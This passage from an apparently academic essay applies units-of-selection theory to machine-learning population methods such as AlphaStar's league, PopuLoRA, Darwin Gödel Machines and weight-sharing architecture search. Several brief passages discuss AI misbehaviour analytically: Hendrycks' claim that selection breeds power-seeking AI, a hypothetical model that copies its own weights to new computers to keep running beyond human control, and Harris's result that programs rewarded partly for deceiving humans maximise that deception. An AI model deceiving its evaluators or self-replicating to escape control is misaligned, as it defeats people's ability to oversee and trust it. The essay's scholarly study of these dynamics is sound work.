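The league shows how stored models can become an environment for models that are still learning, although it was not population-based training in the usual sense, since strong agents did not overwrite weak ones. A frozen player no longer learns, but it still runs whenever a learning agent plays against it. For the main agents, the software chose past players in proportion to how often they beat the agent. If three of them beat it in 60%, 30% and 10% of games, the agent would meet them in those proportions. This is a little like selection, since a frozen player that wins more often also runs more often, but it does not become more numerous, so no replicator spreads.

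It is also difficult to say which StarCraft model is best, because A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A. A model's rating therefore depends on the mix of opponents. The agents that targeted the main agents got worse over time by the league's general standard, but in a simplified experiment, adding them still raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693. Adding the other exploiters raised it to 1,824.

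PopuLoRA links the scores of different models even more closely. Four teachers write programming problems and four students try to solve them. The software pairs each teacher with a student and gives the teacher a reward of 1 − *ρ* for each valid problem, where *ρ* is the fraction of the student's eight attempts that succeed. A problem solved in two attempts earns 0.75, and one solved in six earns 0.25. A problem that the student never solves earns zero, so that teachers don't gain from writing impossible problems. The reward for the same problem can therefore range from high to zero, depending on the student.

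A student's score can fall because the teachers have improved. Solve rates in PopuLoRA rose and fell throughout training as the students and teachers took turns getting ahead. In the comparison run, a single model wrote problems for itself and soon solved nearly all of them, but they had become very easy. By step 100, one of them was a program that multiplied a number by three. Although the single model had looked better during training, it scored 17.3% on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of recent competition problems, while the population averaged 27.0%.

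Each reward is for a teacher-student pair, but selection acts on teachers and students separately. Every ten steps, the software ranks the teachers against one another and the students against one another, and replaces the lowest-ranked model in each group. A successful teacher therefore spreads without its student. The interactors are the individual teachers and students, each in an environment that includes the other group. In contrast, each of the 2017 image generators spread together with its discriminator, so it is reasonable to treat that pair as one interactor.

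The copying rule settles most of the two-level cases that worried Sober and Wilson. If the software kept two-player teams together and copied the winning team, the team would be the interactor, even if each game looked the same to a spectator.

### Breeding and natural selection

Population-based training looks more like breeding than natural selection because people choose the score. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make a broader version of this argument about AI in *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection and will therefore tend to produce selfish, power-seeking systems.

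Boudry and Friederich agree that the conditions hold but think they are too weak to support the prediction. Following Godfrey-Smith, they treat evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, such as how faithful copying is and how much an individual's success depends on its own characteristics. AI development differs from typical cases because improvements pass between separate lineages, engineers can make large changes at once, and people guide both variation and selection. They compare it to domestication, in which people control reproduction. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from breeding, so selection need not favour selfishness. But selection by people doesn't guarantee safety, since they have also bred dogs to fight.

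Boudry and Friederich extend the argument to replicators. Cocker spaniels have floppy ears because people like them, and describing the dog's genes as manipulating breeders adds nothing to that explanation. They conclude that talk of selfish replicators is mainly useful when no intelligent agent is doing the selecting.

This is a good objection to predicting a model's motives from the bare fact that it evolved, but a much weaker one to using the roles of replicator and vehicle. Boudry and Friederich write that human intention "makes no difference at all" to the process of natural selection, and that selfish-gene language is not strictly wrong for domestic animals. Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with breeding for a similar reason. A breeder chooses a dog for its speed, but the puppies inherit its genes. We can likewise distinguish what the exploit step copies from what the evaluation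 scores without assuming that either has an interest in survival.

The distinction is useful here partly because breeders choose less than they seem to. Darwin wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". In population-based training, the visible character is usually a single number. Xu and colleagues chose the tasks, the permitted temperatures and the rule for copying, but not the median temperature of 0.0574. People also don't choose the harmful patterns that can spread with a good set of weights, or the lucky scores that get a model copied. By Godfrey-Smith's standard, luck makes the process less Darwinian whether or not people are in charge, because success depends less on the model itself.

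People's control over copying also varies. They decide whether to launch, abort or modify a whole training run, but within a run the software replaces models by rule. Boudry and Friederich say that human designers make these decisions for any particular digital entity, even when they use evolutionary algorithms, but this is true only of the run as a whole. In PopuLoRA, people set the rules of the contest, while the difficulty of each problem depends on the teachers and students.

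All these systems are still far from selection in the wild. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry reports that the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments without human control. Population-based training is a breeder scenario, since people set its rules and can stop the run. A model that kept itself running by copying its own weights to new computers would be different, because its survival there would no longer depend on a score that somebody chose.

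## Whether a lineage can be a unit of selection

Jaderberg and colleagues drew the full family tree of the population for two of their 2017 runs, one with image-generating networks and one with Atari agents. In both trees, every final model descends from the same initial model. Much the same trees could appear if no model had been any better than the others, so this shared ancestry doesn't show that one lineage outcompeted the rest.

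### Common ancestry by chance

Population-based training loses founders in the same way that an isolated village loses surnames. If surnames pass from father to son and no new ones arrive, a name disappears when the men who carry it have no sons. Eventually everyone has the same surname, even if it never helped anybody. In population-based training, a weak model copies only one other model, so the number of initial models with living descendants can fall but never rise, as Jaderberg and colleagues point out.

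Geneticists usually study this process with the Wright-Fisher model, in which each of *N* individuals gets a random parent from the *N* individuals of the previous generation. Two individuals therefore share a parent with probability 1/*N*. If we trace ancestry backwards until *k* separate lines remain, there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs of lines, so the next two lines meet after about 2*N*/(*k*(*k* − 1)) generations. Adding up these waits from *k* = *N* down to *k* = 2 gives 2(*N* − 1) generations. A population of 40 equal models would therefore take about 78 generations to reach a common ancestor.

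The last two lines account for 40 of those 78 generations, so two founders' families will often coexist for a long time by chance. Jaderberg and colleagues noticed that large sub-populations survived for much of training, and took this as a sign that the algorithm was exploring several promising solutions. They may be right, but chance copying could also explain the survival.

Population-based training replaces only part of the population at a time, so a common ancestor takes longer to emerge. With 40 models, truncation selection replaces eight each round. If the scores were pure noise, drawn afresh every round, all the models would share a common ancestor after about 130 rounds on average. The image-generating run had 45 members and time for 200 rounds. For a population of that size, the same calculation gives an average of about 150 rounds, and roughly four in five such runs would reach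 a single ancestor within 200 rounds. The run's family tree is therefore about what random scores would produce.

The Atari tree is harder to judge. Those populations had between 10 and 80 members, and a run had time for between 25 and 250 rounds. By chance alone, 10 models would take about 30 rounds to all descend from a single ancestor, and 80 models would take about 265. A single ancestor could therefore be expected or surprising, depending on the population's size and the number of rounds.

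Selection can make one family take over much faster. If one founder's descendants always outscored the rest, they would roughly double in number each round until they filled the top fifth of the population, and then gain eight places a round. They would fill all 40 places in seven or eight rounds rather than 130. In the earlier example with four models and fixed scores, copies of A replace everything else in three rounds. If the ranking were random each round, one founder's family would need nine rounds on average to take over. Real runs probably fall in between. In the Atari tree, some models scored far below their parents even late in training, so a family could lose its lead between rounds.

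One way to tell chance from selection is to simulate the same copying rule many times with random rankings and count how often a common ancestor appears as early as it did in the real run. The simulation needs no neural networks, so it would take very little compute. Repeating the real run from the same initial models would take much more compute, but it is a better test. By chance, each of 40 founders should take over the population in about one run in 40. If the same founder keeps taking over, it must have some advantage.

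Even then, the advantage might belong entirely to individual models. The exploit step compares one model's score with another's, and a family grows because its members score higher.

### Records of descent and selected lineages

Any copying process leaves a record of which model came from which, and a lineage is first of all part of that record. A lineage can be an evolver, in Hull's sense, even if selection never acts on it. For a lineage to be selected, something about the lineage has to affect what gets copied. We can test for this by imagining a model with the same weights, settings and score but different relatives. Under truncation selection, the software would treat it the same way if its rank were unchanged. Even the stored donors in Population-Based Post-Training qualify by their own scores and running times.

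Biologists cannot read the rule of selection in a program, so they have to infer it from data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* describe a widely used method, contextual analysis, which Lorraine Heisler and John Damuth introduced in 1987. It fits an equation such as

*w* = *a* + *bz* + *cZ*,

where *w* is an individual's fitness, *z* is its own trait and *Z* is a trait of its group. If *c* differs from zero, the group's trait predicts fitness better than the individual's trait does alone.

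For population-based training, *z* could be a model's score and *Z* the average score of its lineage. Over one round, *c* should be close to zero, because selection depends only on the model's own score. Over ten rounds, *c* might well be positive, because one score is noisy and the scores of close relatives help to estimate how good the model is. Heisler and Damuth warned that their method cannot demonstrate causes by itself, so a positive *c* would not establish that the lineage caused anything.

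In 1988, Damuth and Heisler distinguished two kinds of multilevel selection, which differ in how they measure a group's fitness. In the first kind, a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members. In the second, it is the number of new groups it founds. A bee colony that raises many bees but never sends out a swarm has high fitness by the first measure and zero fitness by the second.

By the first measure, every lineage has a fitness. Suppose A and B descend from one founder and C and D from another. If a copy of A replaces D, the first family has three members and the second has one, but these totals only add up what happened to the four models. The second measure requires a way to tell when a lineage has founded another lineage rather than just grown. Every copy begins a new branch of the tree, so unless something separates the branches, a lineage's number of daughter lineages is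 just its number of copies. Lineages in ordinary population-based training lack the boundaries that hives have and that species more or less have.

### Scoring a model by how its copies train

FIRE PBT, the method in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, judges some models by how their descendants perform, much as dairy breeders judge a bull by the milk of its daughters. It is meant to keep population-based training from favouring models whose learning rates have fallen too early.

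FIRE PBT divides the population into several sub-populations. The first copies models by their current scores, as usual. In the others, a model's fitness depends on how fast a copy of it improves with further training. A separate job, the evaluator, trains this copy, starting from the model's weights and using the hyperparameters of the best model in the next sub-population down. If the evaluator clearly outperforms the model whose hyperparameters it borrowed, that model receives the evaluator's weights, so a copy made for testing can become part of the lineage.

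Scores usually improve faster when they are low, so the software compares evaluators only over a range where their scores overlap. Suppose one evaluator starts at step 1,000 with a score of 60 and reaches 65 at step 1,150, while another starts at step 1,500 with a score of 65. By step 2,000 the second has trained for 500 steps, which the software compares with the first evaluator's 500 steps from 1,150 to 1,650. If the best score in these periods is 70 for the first evaluator and 72 for the second, the first model loses 2 points of fitness and the second gains 2. A model's total fitness is the sum of these differences over all its comparisons.

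On ImageNet, FIRE PBT with 50 workers found schedules that gave an average accuracy of 76.5% when a new network replayed them, which almost matched the hand-tuned schedule. Ordinary population-based training gave 71.7%. Some of the 50 workers were evaluators, but extra computing cannot explain the gain, because FIRE PBT reached 76.0% with only 22 workers. FIRE PBT also learned faster and scored higher than the ordinary method on two simulated-robot tasks, Ant and Humanoid.

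FIRE PBT still selects individual models rather than lineages, even though a model's fate now depends on its offspring. A breeder studies a bull's daughters to learn about the bull, and the evaluator's progress is likewise evidence of how much further the original weights can improve. FIRE PBT selects for this capacity to improve, which the models' current scores don't measure.

### A penalty for large lineages

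*TRON* (Zacharopoulos, Bekou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model's relatives matter more directly. The system evolves small neural networks without gradient descent, and each network's initial connections come from maps of which proteins interact in living organisms. Every network carries its founder's identifier, so the software can count each network's living relatives.

In most generations, new networks compete only within their own lineage, and no lineage can displace another. At regular intervals, the software compares all the networks in a species, which is the software's term for a group of networks that share a source of protein data and a similar design. In these rounds it can divide each network's fitness by 1 + *αL*, where *L* is the number of living networks with the same founder and *α* sets the size of the penalty. If *α* is 0.1, a network with a fitness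 of 0.80 in a lineage of nine has an adjusted fitness of 0.42. A network with a fitness of 0.60 that is alone in its lineage has an adjusted fitness of 0.55, so it ranks higher.

This rule passes the test of changing a model's relatives. The same network with the same score would rank differently if its lineage were smaller, and the size of the lineage isn't evidence of how good the network is. In contextual analysis, *Z* is lineage size and *c* is negative. The lineage matters only as a handicap, because each new member lowers the adjusted fitness of all the others. Waymo's fitness sharing also helped unusual networks, but based on how they differed rather than on their ancestry.

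TRON had the highest average result on all six of its test problems. On CORA, which involves sorting scientific papers by topic, it averaged 82.6% accuracy, compared with 74.3% for the next best method. On California house prices it was barely ahead, at 0.734 against 0.729. These results don't measure the effect of the lineage penalty, because Zacharopoulos and colleagues did not test the system without it. They acknowledge that they cannot yet separate the effects of the protein maps from those of the rules that protect new designs.

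### Rating an agent by its descendants

In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing. Its system evolves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. The language model's weights never change. Each agent passes on its own code, including its tools and its way of working through a problem.

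To produce a child, an agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a set of programming tasks, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its code. The child joins an archive if it runs and can still edit code, however low its score. The system chooses parents from the whole archive, with a probability roughly proportional to an agent's score and inversely proportional to its number of children. Suppose an agent's weight is its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that scores 50% and has four children then has a weight of 0.1, while a childless agent that scores 30% has a weight of 0.3. As in TRON, leaving descendants counts against an agent.

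The method started from a single simple agent. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) collects the results of removing parts of the method, and its Polyglot figures come from a smaller set of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
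|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50% | 38% |
| Greedy search | 39.7% | 30% |
| Original agent writes every change | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, always builds on the newest agent | 23% | 14% |

The archive made the largest difference. A mediocre agent can be the ancestor of a very good one, but a system that always builds on its newest agent cannot return to an earlier one after a bad change. The third row suggests that evolved agents were also better at modifying code than the original agent.

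Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks will also be better at improving itself, since self-improvement is a coding task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) is based on evidence that this assumption is unreliable. It rates each agent by its clade, the biologists' term for an ancestor and all its descendants. As *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, the system turns a clade's successes and failures into a probability distribution for its success rate. It draws one number at random from each agent's distribution and modifies the agent with the highest number.

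Suppose agent P solves 12 of 20 tasks and its children solve 20 of 80, while agent Q solves 9 of 20 and its children solve 45 of 80. P's own score is higher, 60% to 45%, but Q's clade is ahead by 54% to 32% when each agent's results are pooled with its children's. In a simple version of the rule, Q would almost always get the higher draw. A new agent with two successes in four attempts has a much wider distribution, so its draw would still beat Q's about 40% of the time, which gives little-tested branches a chance of being selected.

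The Huxley-Gödel Machine outperformed earlier methods on both SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot while using less computing time. It also used a small model, GPT-5 mini, to develop an agent that matched the best human-designed agents on another set of problems when the agent ran on the full GPT-5.

Other experiments suggest that a good problem-solver is not always a good ancestor. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) recommends testing this directly by giving two agents the same starting program to improve. In one such test, an agent discovered by search and one designed by people each ran three times and finished at 0.780 and 0.782 respectively. In another, a program that had improved its own method of improving programs did better than the original with GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. An agent's value as an ancestor may therefore depend on which language model its descendants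 use.

The case for calling the clade a unit of selection is stronger here than in FIRE PBT, because the score belongs to the whole clade and can change when a grandchild succeeds at something its grandparent never attempted. But the system responds to a good clade by modifying the agent at its root, not by copying the whole clade. Clades also overlap, since an agent's success counts for all its ancestors, whereas groups in multilevel selection are normally separate, so that one can replace another.

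I suspect the dairy bull is again the right comparison.

The system uses descendants' results only as evidence of how good an agent is at producing strong descendants. If we could measure that ability directly, the system could ignore those results. TRON's lineage penalty is different because it depends on the size of a network's family, however much we know about the network itself.

### Copying the record of descent

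*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm that copies a network's record of descent. The algorithm evolved networks with more than four million weights to play Atari games, without gradient descent. Each generation had about a thousand networks. The best became parents, and each child received its parent's weights plus a small random change to every weight. The single best network also passed into the next generation unaltered. Across 13 games, this method did about as well as the leading gradient-based methods of the time.

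Computers generate random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Such and colleagues therefore didn't need to store the weights. They stored the seed for the initial network and one seed for each later mutation. If *θ*ₙ is the network after *n* mutations and *τ*ₙ is the latest seed, then

*θ*ₙ = *θ*ₙ₋₁ + *σε*(*τ*ₙ),

where *ε*(*τ*ₙ) is the list of random numbers that the seed produces and *σ* sets the size of the change. To make a child, the software copies the parent's list of seeds and adds one. To run the child, it rebuilds the weights from the list.

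The list of seeds grows with the number of generations, not with the size of the network. Each seed takes 28 bits, so 500 mutations need 1,750 bytes, whereas four million weights at four bytes each need 16 million. Such and colleagues report that their final Atari networks were 8,000 to 50,000 times smaller in this form. The method works only if the network's whole history consists of mutations generated from seeds. A network trained by gradient descent would also need its training data and every training step, and rebuilding it would mean training it again.

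The seeds are much better replicators than the weights. Every mutation changes all four million weights, so only the best set, which is kept unaltered, lasts more than one generation. A seed stays the same in every descendant, as a gene does. The equation only adds changes together, so their order doesn't affect the final weights. Software could in principle leave out one harmful mutation, or combine seeds from two parents, and so separate useful changes from the harmful ones that spread with them. Such and colleagues left out this recombination for simplicity. It might not work well, because a mutation that helps with one set of changes may do harm with another.

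The change of format gives the algorithm a different replicator, but the unit of selection is still the individual network, not the lineage. The software scores the network it rebuilds from the list, and it would choose the same parents if it had stored the weights as an ordinary file. The list also contains only one line of ancestors and no information about siblings or cousins.

### A theory of systems that design their successors

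*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) studies lineages over a much longer period. In the theory, AI systems write their own successors, and people decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive. Biological mutations are mostly small and roughly reversible, but a program could design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris therefore represents evolution as movement along an infinite tree of possible programs, in which no branch returns to an earlier program.

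Two quantities drive the model. *Q*ₙₘ is the probability that program *m* designs program *n* as its successor, and depends only on how *m* works. The fitness *f*ₘ is the amount of computing that people allow for *m*'s descendants. If *y*ₘ(*t*) is the quantity of program *m* at time *t*, then

*y*ₙ(*t* + 1) = Σₘ *Q*ₙₘ *f*ₘ *y*ₘ(*t*).

A program's own fitness is a poor predictor of how its line will do. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have 1.5. After one generation, A's line is three times as large as B's. After four generations, B's line is slightly larger, at 3.4 to 3, and after 20 it makes up 99.9% of the combined population.

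Harris measures long-run success by the lineage exponent. If *Z*ₙ(*s*) is the total size of *n*'s line after *s* generations, starting from one unit, the exponent is the limit of *Z*ₙ(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* grows. It is 1 for A and 1.5 for B. Equivalently, the exponent is the long-run geometric mean of the line's average fitness in each generation. A line whose average fitness alternates between 0.5 and 2 has an exponent of 1, so it doesn't grow in the long run, even though the arithmetic mean is 1.25. Where the limit doesn't exist, Harris uses upper and lower bounds instead.

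A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line includes everything the descendant produces. Over time, any branch whose exponent has fallen below that of the first program shrinks to a negligible share. If each generation has exactly one program with the highest exponent, selection produces common ancestry, with all programs far enough in the future descending from that one. The model treats quantities as continuous, so a line cannot disappear through bad luck as it can among 40 models.

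The exponent resembles the clade ratings of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, but those ratings use the descendants tested so far, while the exponent depends only on the distant future. A program whose descendants did badly for a thousand generations and well from then on would have a high exponent. Nobody could select programs by this measure in practice, and nobody does so in the model, where people reward each program separately and the exponent describes the result. In Damuth and Heisler's terms, this is at most the first kind of multilevel selection.

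Average fitness can fall in this model, since a single chain of programs, each worse than the last, satisfies all the basic assumptions. To guarantee improvement, Harris adds a condition called *η*-locking. Every program must have a probability of at least *η* of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches the highest value that any line can reach, and locked copies take over almost the whole population.

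A weaker condition requires only that each program has at least a probability *η* of producing a successor that is no less fit, whether or not the successor is a copy. This guarantees only that the long-run geometric mean of fitness is at least *η* times the highest reachable value, or a tenth of the maximum if *η* is 0.1. Average fitness may rise and fall forever under this condition.

The contrast bears on whether evolution needs replicators. Like Lewontin, Harris allows selection without exact copying, but his model's strongest guarantee of progress depends on lines of exact copies. This gives some support to Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's view that long-run evolution needs replicators, but the support is limited because Harris shows that locking is sufficient, not that it is necessary. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive partly serves the same purpose by keeping old agents unchanged, although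 they don't multiply.

Harris also considers what happens if people reward programs partly for deceiving them. Fitness is then the sum of a contribution from real ability and one from deception, and programs inherit the two independently. Under locking and limited fitness, both contributions approach their maximum. This result depends on the contributions being additive and independent. If deceptive programs were worse at designing able successors, for instance, the proof would no longer apply. Automatic tests could remove the advantage of deceiving human judges, though programs might still find ways to exploit the tests.

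The locked copies must also keep the same fitness, which they would not do in settings like AlphaStar's league or PopuLoRA, where a model's score depends on its opponents. Harris's programs don't communicate, respond to one another or change their designs in response to what people do. They also cannot combine code from two lines, so each program has one parent and its ancestry is a single chain.

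## Architecture search and weights shared by many models

A list of random seeds can stand in for a network because it determines every weight. Evolutionary architecture search copies only a description of the network's architecture, which specifies the operations the network performs and which results feed into which later steps. The search software copies the description of a successful architecture, changes a detail and builds a network from the new version. Training then sets the weights.

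NEAT, an early method, describes a network by listing every node and connection, which Zacharopoulos and colleagues consider impractical for large modern networks. A later version, HyperNEAT, evolves a small network that computes each connection's weight from the positions of the two neurons it joins, so a short description can produce a large network. Zacharopoulos and colleagues also point out that a small edit to a description can disproportionately change what the network does. A child may therefore not perform like its parent, even if the description is copied almost exactly.

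### Copying the description and discarding the network

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, used a short description of each network. Their image classifiers were stacks of two kinds of module, called cells, and the software evolved only the wiring inside each kind. A cell combines results in five steps. Each step takes two earlier results, applies an operation to each, such as averaging neighbouring values, and adds the outcomes. Each step therefore involves four choices (two sources and two operations), which makes 20 per cell. The whole description contains 40 choices, whereas the final networks had about three million weights.

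The search starts with 100 random descriptions and trains a network from each. In every cycle, the software draws 25 members at random and takes the most accurate as the parent. It copies the parent's description and, 95% of the time, changes one of the 40 choices. It then trains a new network from random weights, scores it on separate images, adds it to the population and removes the oldest member. A full experiment trained 20,000 networks and used 450 graphics processors for about a week.

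Among the methods that breed neural networks, architecture search in which only a network's description is inherited most closely matches Dawkins's two roles. The description is the replicator, and the trained network is the vehicle, which is scored on images and then discarded with everything it has learned. Training resembles the growth of an embryo, since it turns a short inherited description into a working network.

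The best description also worked on a task other than the one on which it evolved. The search used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Real and colleagues then enlarged the winning design and trained it on ImageNet with new weights, keeping none from CIFAR-10. It reached 82.8% accuracy, about level with the best architectures of the time.

Exact copies of a description are rare, though. Each member has about a 22% chance of being in the sample each cycle, so one that stayed the most accurate for its whole life of 100 cycles would become a parent about 22 times. Only one or two of those children would have its exact description. A single choice has about a 98% chance of reaching a child unchanged. Single choices and small groups of them easily pass Williams's test, while a whole description mutates nearly as fast as selection can multiply it. But the software never recombines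 descriptions, so a bad choice can still spread along with good ones in the same description until a mutation replaces it.

### Removing the oldest model

Removing the oldest member eventually discards even the best network in the population. Real and colleagues adopted this rule in place of the usual one, which removed the worst network in the random sample, because training is noisy. Two training runs of the same architecture can differ in accuracy by a point or so. If these errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the luckiest of 20,000 networks will score about four points above its architecture's average.

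Under the usual rule of removing the worst network, one that scored well by luck may stay for the whole experiment and become a parent thousands of times. If the software removes the oldest instead, the network, as a vehicle, is gone after 100 cycles, and its description can last longer only through its children. Each child has to train from scratch and doesn't inherit the luck, so the children tend to score about as well as the architecture normally does. If those scores are poor, they rarely become parents and the architecture dies out.

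Real and colleagues compared the two rules in five small-scale settings that differed in their images and range of possible architectures. Removing the oldest gave significantly higher accuracy in all but one, a version of ImageNet on which the runs were extremely short. In the two settings with the most possible architectures, every run that removed the oldest beat every run that removed the worst. Three full-scale runs agreed with this result, but they are too few to add much evidence.

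They also tried both rules on a problem without neural networks. The software evolved strings of zeros and ones, and a string's score was its fraction of zeros plus a random error of about one point. The rules did equally well on short strings, but removing the oldest did better than removing the worst on long ones. This supports the idea that ageing helps with noise. It could help because a design has to score well repeatedly to survive, or because no single member can fill the population with its children. Both effects are present in the toy problem, and a rule that removed the worst but regularly retrained the survivors would help to separate them.

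The search may also have favoured fast networks, although speed was not part of the score. The evolved networks needed less computation than equally accurate ones found by reinforcement learning, a rival method. Real and colleagues speculate that fast networks finish training sooner and so start reproducing sooner, which in Dawkins's terms is an advantage in fecundity.

### Children that inherit trained weights

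*Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (Real, Moore and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier, different system from the same group. It kept 1,000 networks, picked two at random, deleted the worse and copied the better. The copy underwent one mutation, such as an extra layer, a different filter size or a new learning rate, and then trained for 25,600 steps. It kept its parent's trained weights in every layer whose shape still matched, so changing a layer's filter size, for instance, discarded only that layer's filters. One of the possible mutations made no change, so the copy only received more training.

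This is Lamarckian inheritance, and it blurs the distinction between replicator and vehicle. A child inherits most of its parent's trained weights along with the architecture description, so its score depends partly on how long its ancestors trained. A promising new architecture that has lost many of its weights may score lower than a mediocre one whose weights have been trained over twenty generations.

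Five runs on CIFAR-10 averaged 94.1% accuracy. A run in which every child started from random weights reached 92.2%, and one that chose parents and victims at random reached 87.3%. The networks without inheritance were probably undertrained whatever their design, because by the group's account 25,600 steps are too few to train a large network fully. The gap of about two points is therefore not evidence that inheritance finds better architectures. Inherited weights can also keep a population from improving. In one smaller experiment, a population that had stalled began improving again after the researchers reset all its weights three times.

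### Many candidates on one set of weights

Training thousands of networks separately takes a lot of computation, and inheritance reduces it only partly. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) made all the candidates share the weights of one large network, which contained every candidate architecture as a part. Researchers now call such a network a supernet, and the approach one-shot search. In a common version, the software picks one candidate for each small batch of training examples, switches on its parts of the supernet and updates only those weights. Afterwards it can score any candidate by switching on the right parts, with no separate training.

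When candidates share weights, training one can make another worse. Suppose candidates A and B share a single weight *w*, and that A's error is (*w* − 1)² and B's is (*w* − 3)². If *w* is 2, both errors are 1. One step of gradient descent for A, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves *w* to 1.8. A's error falls to 0.64 and B's rises to 1.44, although B's description is unchanged and B has not been trained.

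Benyahia, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Multi-model Forgetting*, demonstrated the effect with two networks that read handwritten digits. They trained the first fully and then trained the second, which shared some of its layers. The first network's accuracy dropped sharply, and it dropped further when the two shared more layers. Their remedy adds a penalty to the second network's training error:

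(*α*/2) Σ *F*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ − *θ̂*ᵢ)²

Here *θ̂*ᵢ is the value of shared weight *i* after the first network's training, *F*ᵢ estimates how much the first network depends on that weight, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. Weights the first network depends on more therefore change less. The penalty removed 99% of the damage when the first network had been fully trained, and 52% when its training had stopped early. In an architecture search on CIFAR-10, it reduced the final network's error from 4.87% to 3.81%.

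In AlphaStar's league, a model's score could change because of what its opponents did, but they didn't change its weights. In one-shot search, training a candidate's rivals changes some of the candidate's own weights, so a rising score is weak evidence of better architectures. In a search that Dhanush M and Joseph (2026) report in *Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search*, the best score in the pool rose from 28.4% to 41.3% in the last round. They note that better candidates can't explain the whole increase, because the shared weights had also improved.

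### How well shared weights rank the candidates

The approach works only if candidates that score well on shared weights would also do well with weights of their own. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* with a search space of 64 architectures, few enough to train each one separately ten times. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Shared weights gave a tau of about 0.46 to 0.51 against the true ranking, so roughly three pairs in four were in the right order. One round of separate training gave 0.80, or nine pairs in ten. On average, the top candidate on shared weights was about the seventeenth best of the 64.

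The ranking also depended on when the researchers scored the candidates. Within one run, tau ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 over the last ten passes through the data. Near the end, a single batch of training could make a candidate the top scorer. The shared weights were a poor basis for comparing candidates directly, but when each candidate took its own copy and trained alone for only five batches, tau rose to nearly 0.8.

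Some recent results look much better. *Breaking Robustness Barriers in Cognitive Diagnosis* (2026), on models that estimate what students know, reports a correlation close to 1 for 50 random architectures on one measure of accuracy. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic neural architecture search for clinical prediction from electronic health records*, tested 150 architectures on six medical prediction tasks. The correlation between rankings based on shared weights and rankings based on full separate training was about 0.95 for predicting future diagnoses, but between 0.41 and 0.57 for predicting deaths and readmissions. Each candidate started from the shared weights and then trained separately for a while, which probably helped. Scoring 30 candidates took 59 minutes of processor time on one set of hospital records, compared with 900 minutes for full separate training.

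Random architectures are easier to rank because many of them are clearly bad. Selection has to choose among the good ones, and the newest evidence on that is less encouraging. Dhanush M and Joseph picked five finalists for an image classification task, whose scores on shared weights were all within a tenth of a point of each other. After separate training, the finalist with the highest shared-weight score came third. In a second search, for networks that label every pixel of a street scene, they compared an existing design with four variants.

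| Candidate | Shared weights | After 50,000 updates alone | After 150,000 updates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing design | 44.52 | 60.60 | 66.00 |
| Variant 1 | 44.76 | 61.48 | 64.96 |
| Variant 2 | 44.70 | 59.85 | dropped |
| Variant 3 | 44.65 | 58.23 | dropped |
| Variant 4 | 44.48 | 60.75 | 66.61 |

The eventual winner had ranked last on shared weights, and the candidate that had ranked first ended up behind the existing design. Five finalists from one search are too few to show how often this happens, and their differences on shared weights were tiny. But the result agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found in 2020, that bad architectures reliably ranked low while good ones were almost impossible to tell apart. Shared weights are useful for throwing out the worst candidates, but it is safer to choose the winner after training each of the last few with its own weights.

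In all these searches, the descriptions are still the replicators, at least where the software breeds new candidates from old ones. The shared weights are part of every vehicle, but they do not compete within the search because there is no second set of weights that could replace them.

### Adapters on a frozen base

Dhanush M and Joseph tried to reduce the interference between candidates by giving each source of input its own small correction to the shared filters. Populations of language models use the same kind of correction but also freeze the shared part, so training one member can't affect another's score.

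The correction is the product of two thin matrices. If a layer of the base model has a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix *W*, the adapted layer uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096. The 8 is the adapter's rank. *W* contains about 16.8 million numbers, and *B* and *A* together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Xu and colleagues used adapters of rank 8 in Population-Based Post-Training, and *PopuLoRA* used rank 32. Sharing the base also saves time. *PopuLoRA* trained eight adapters on one machine in 1.31 times the time it took to train one.

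The frozen base meets all of Dawkins's criteria for a replicator. It can be copied perfectly, as many times as there are machines to hold the copies, and unlike the adapters it does not change between rounds of copying. But selection within the run cannot make it more or less common, because all eight members have the same base from start to finish, whichever adapters win.

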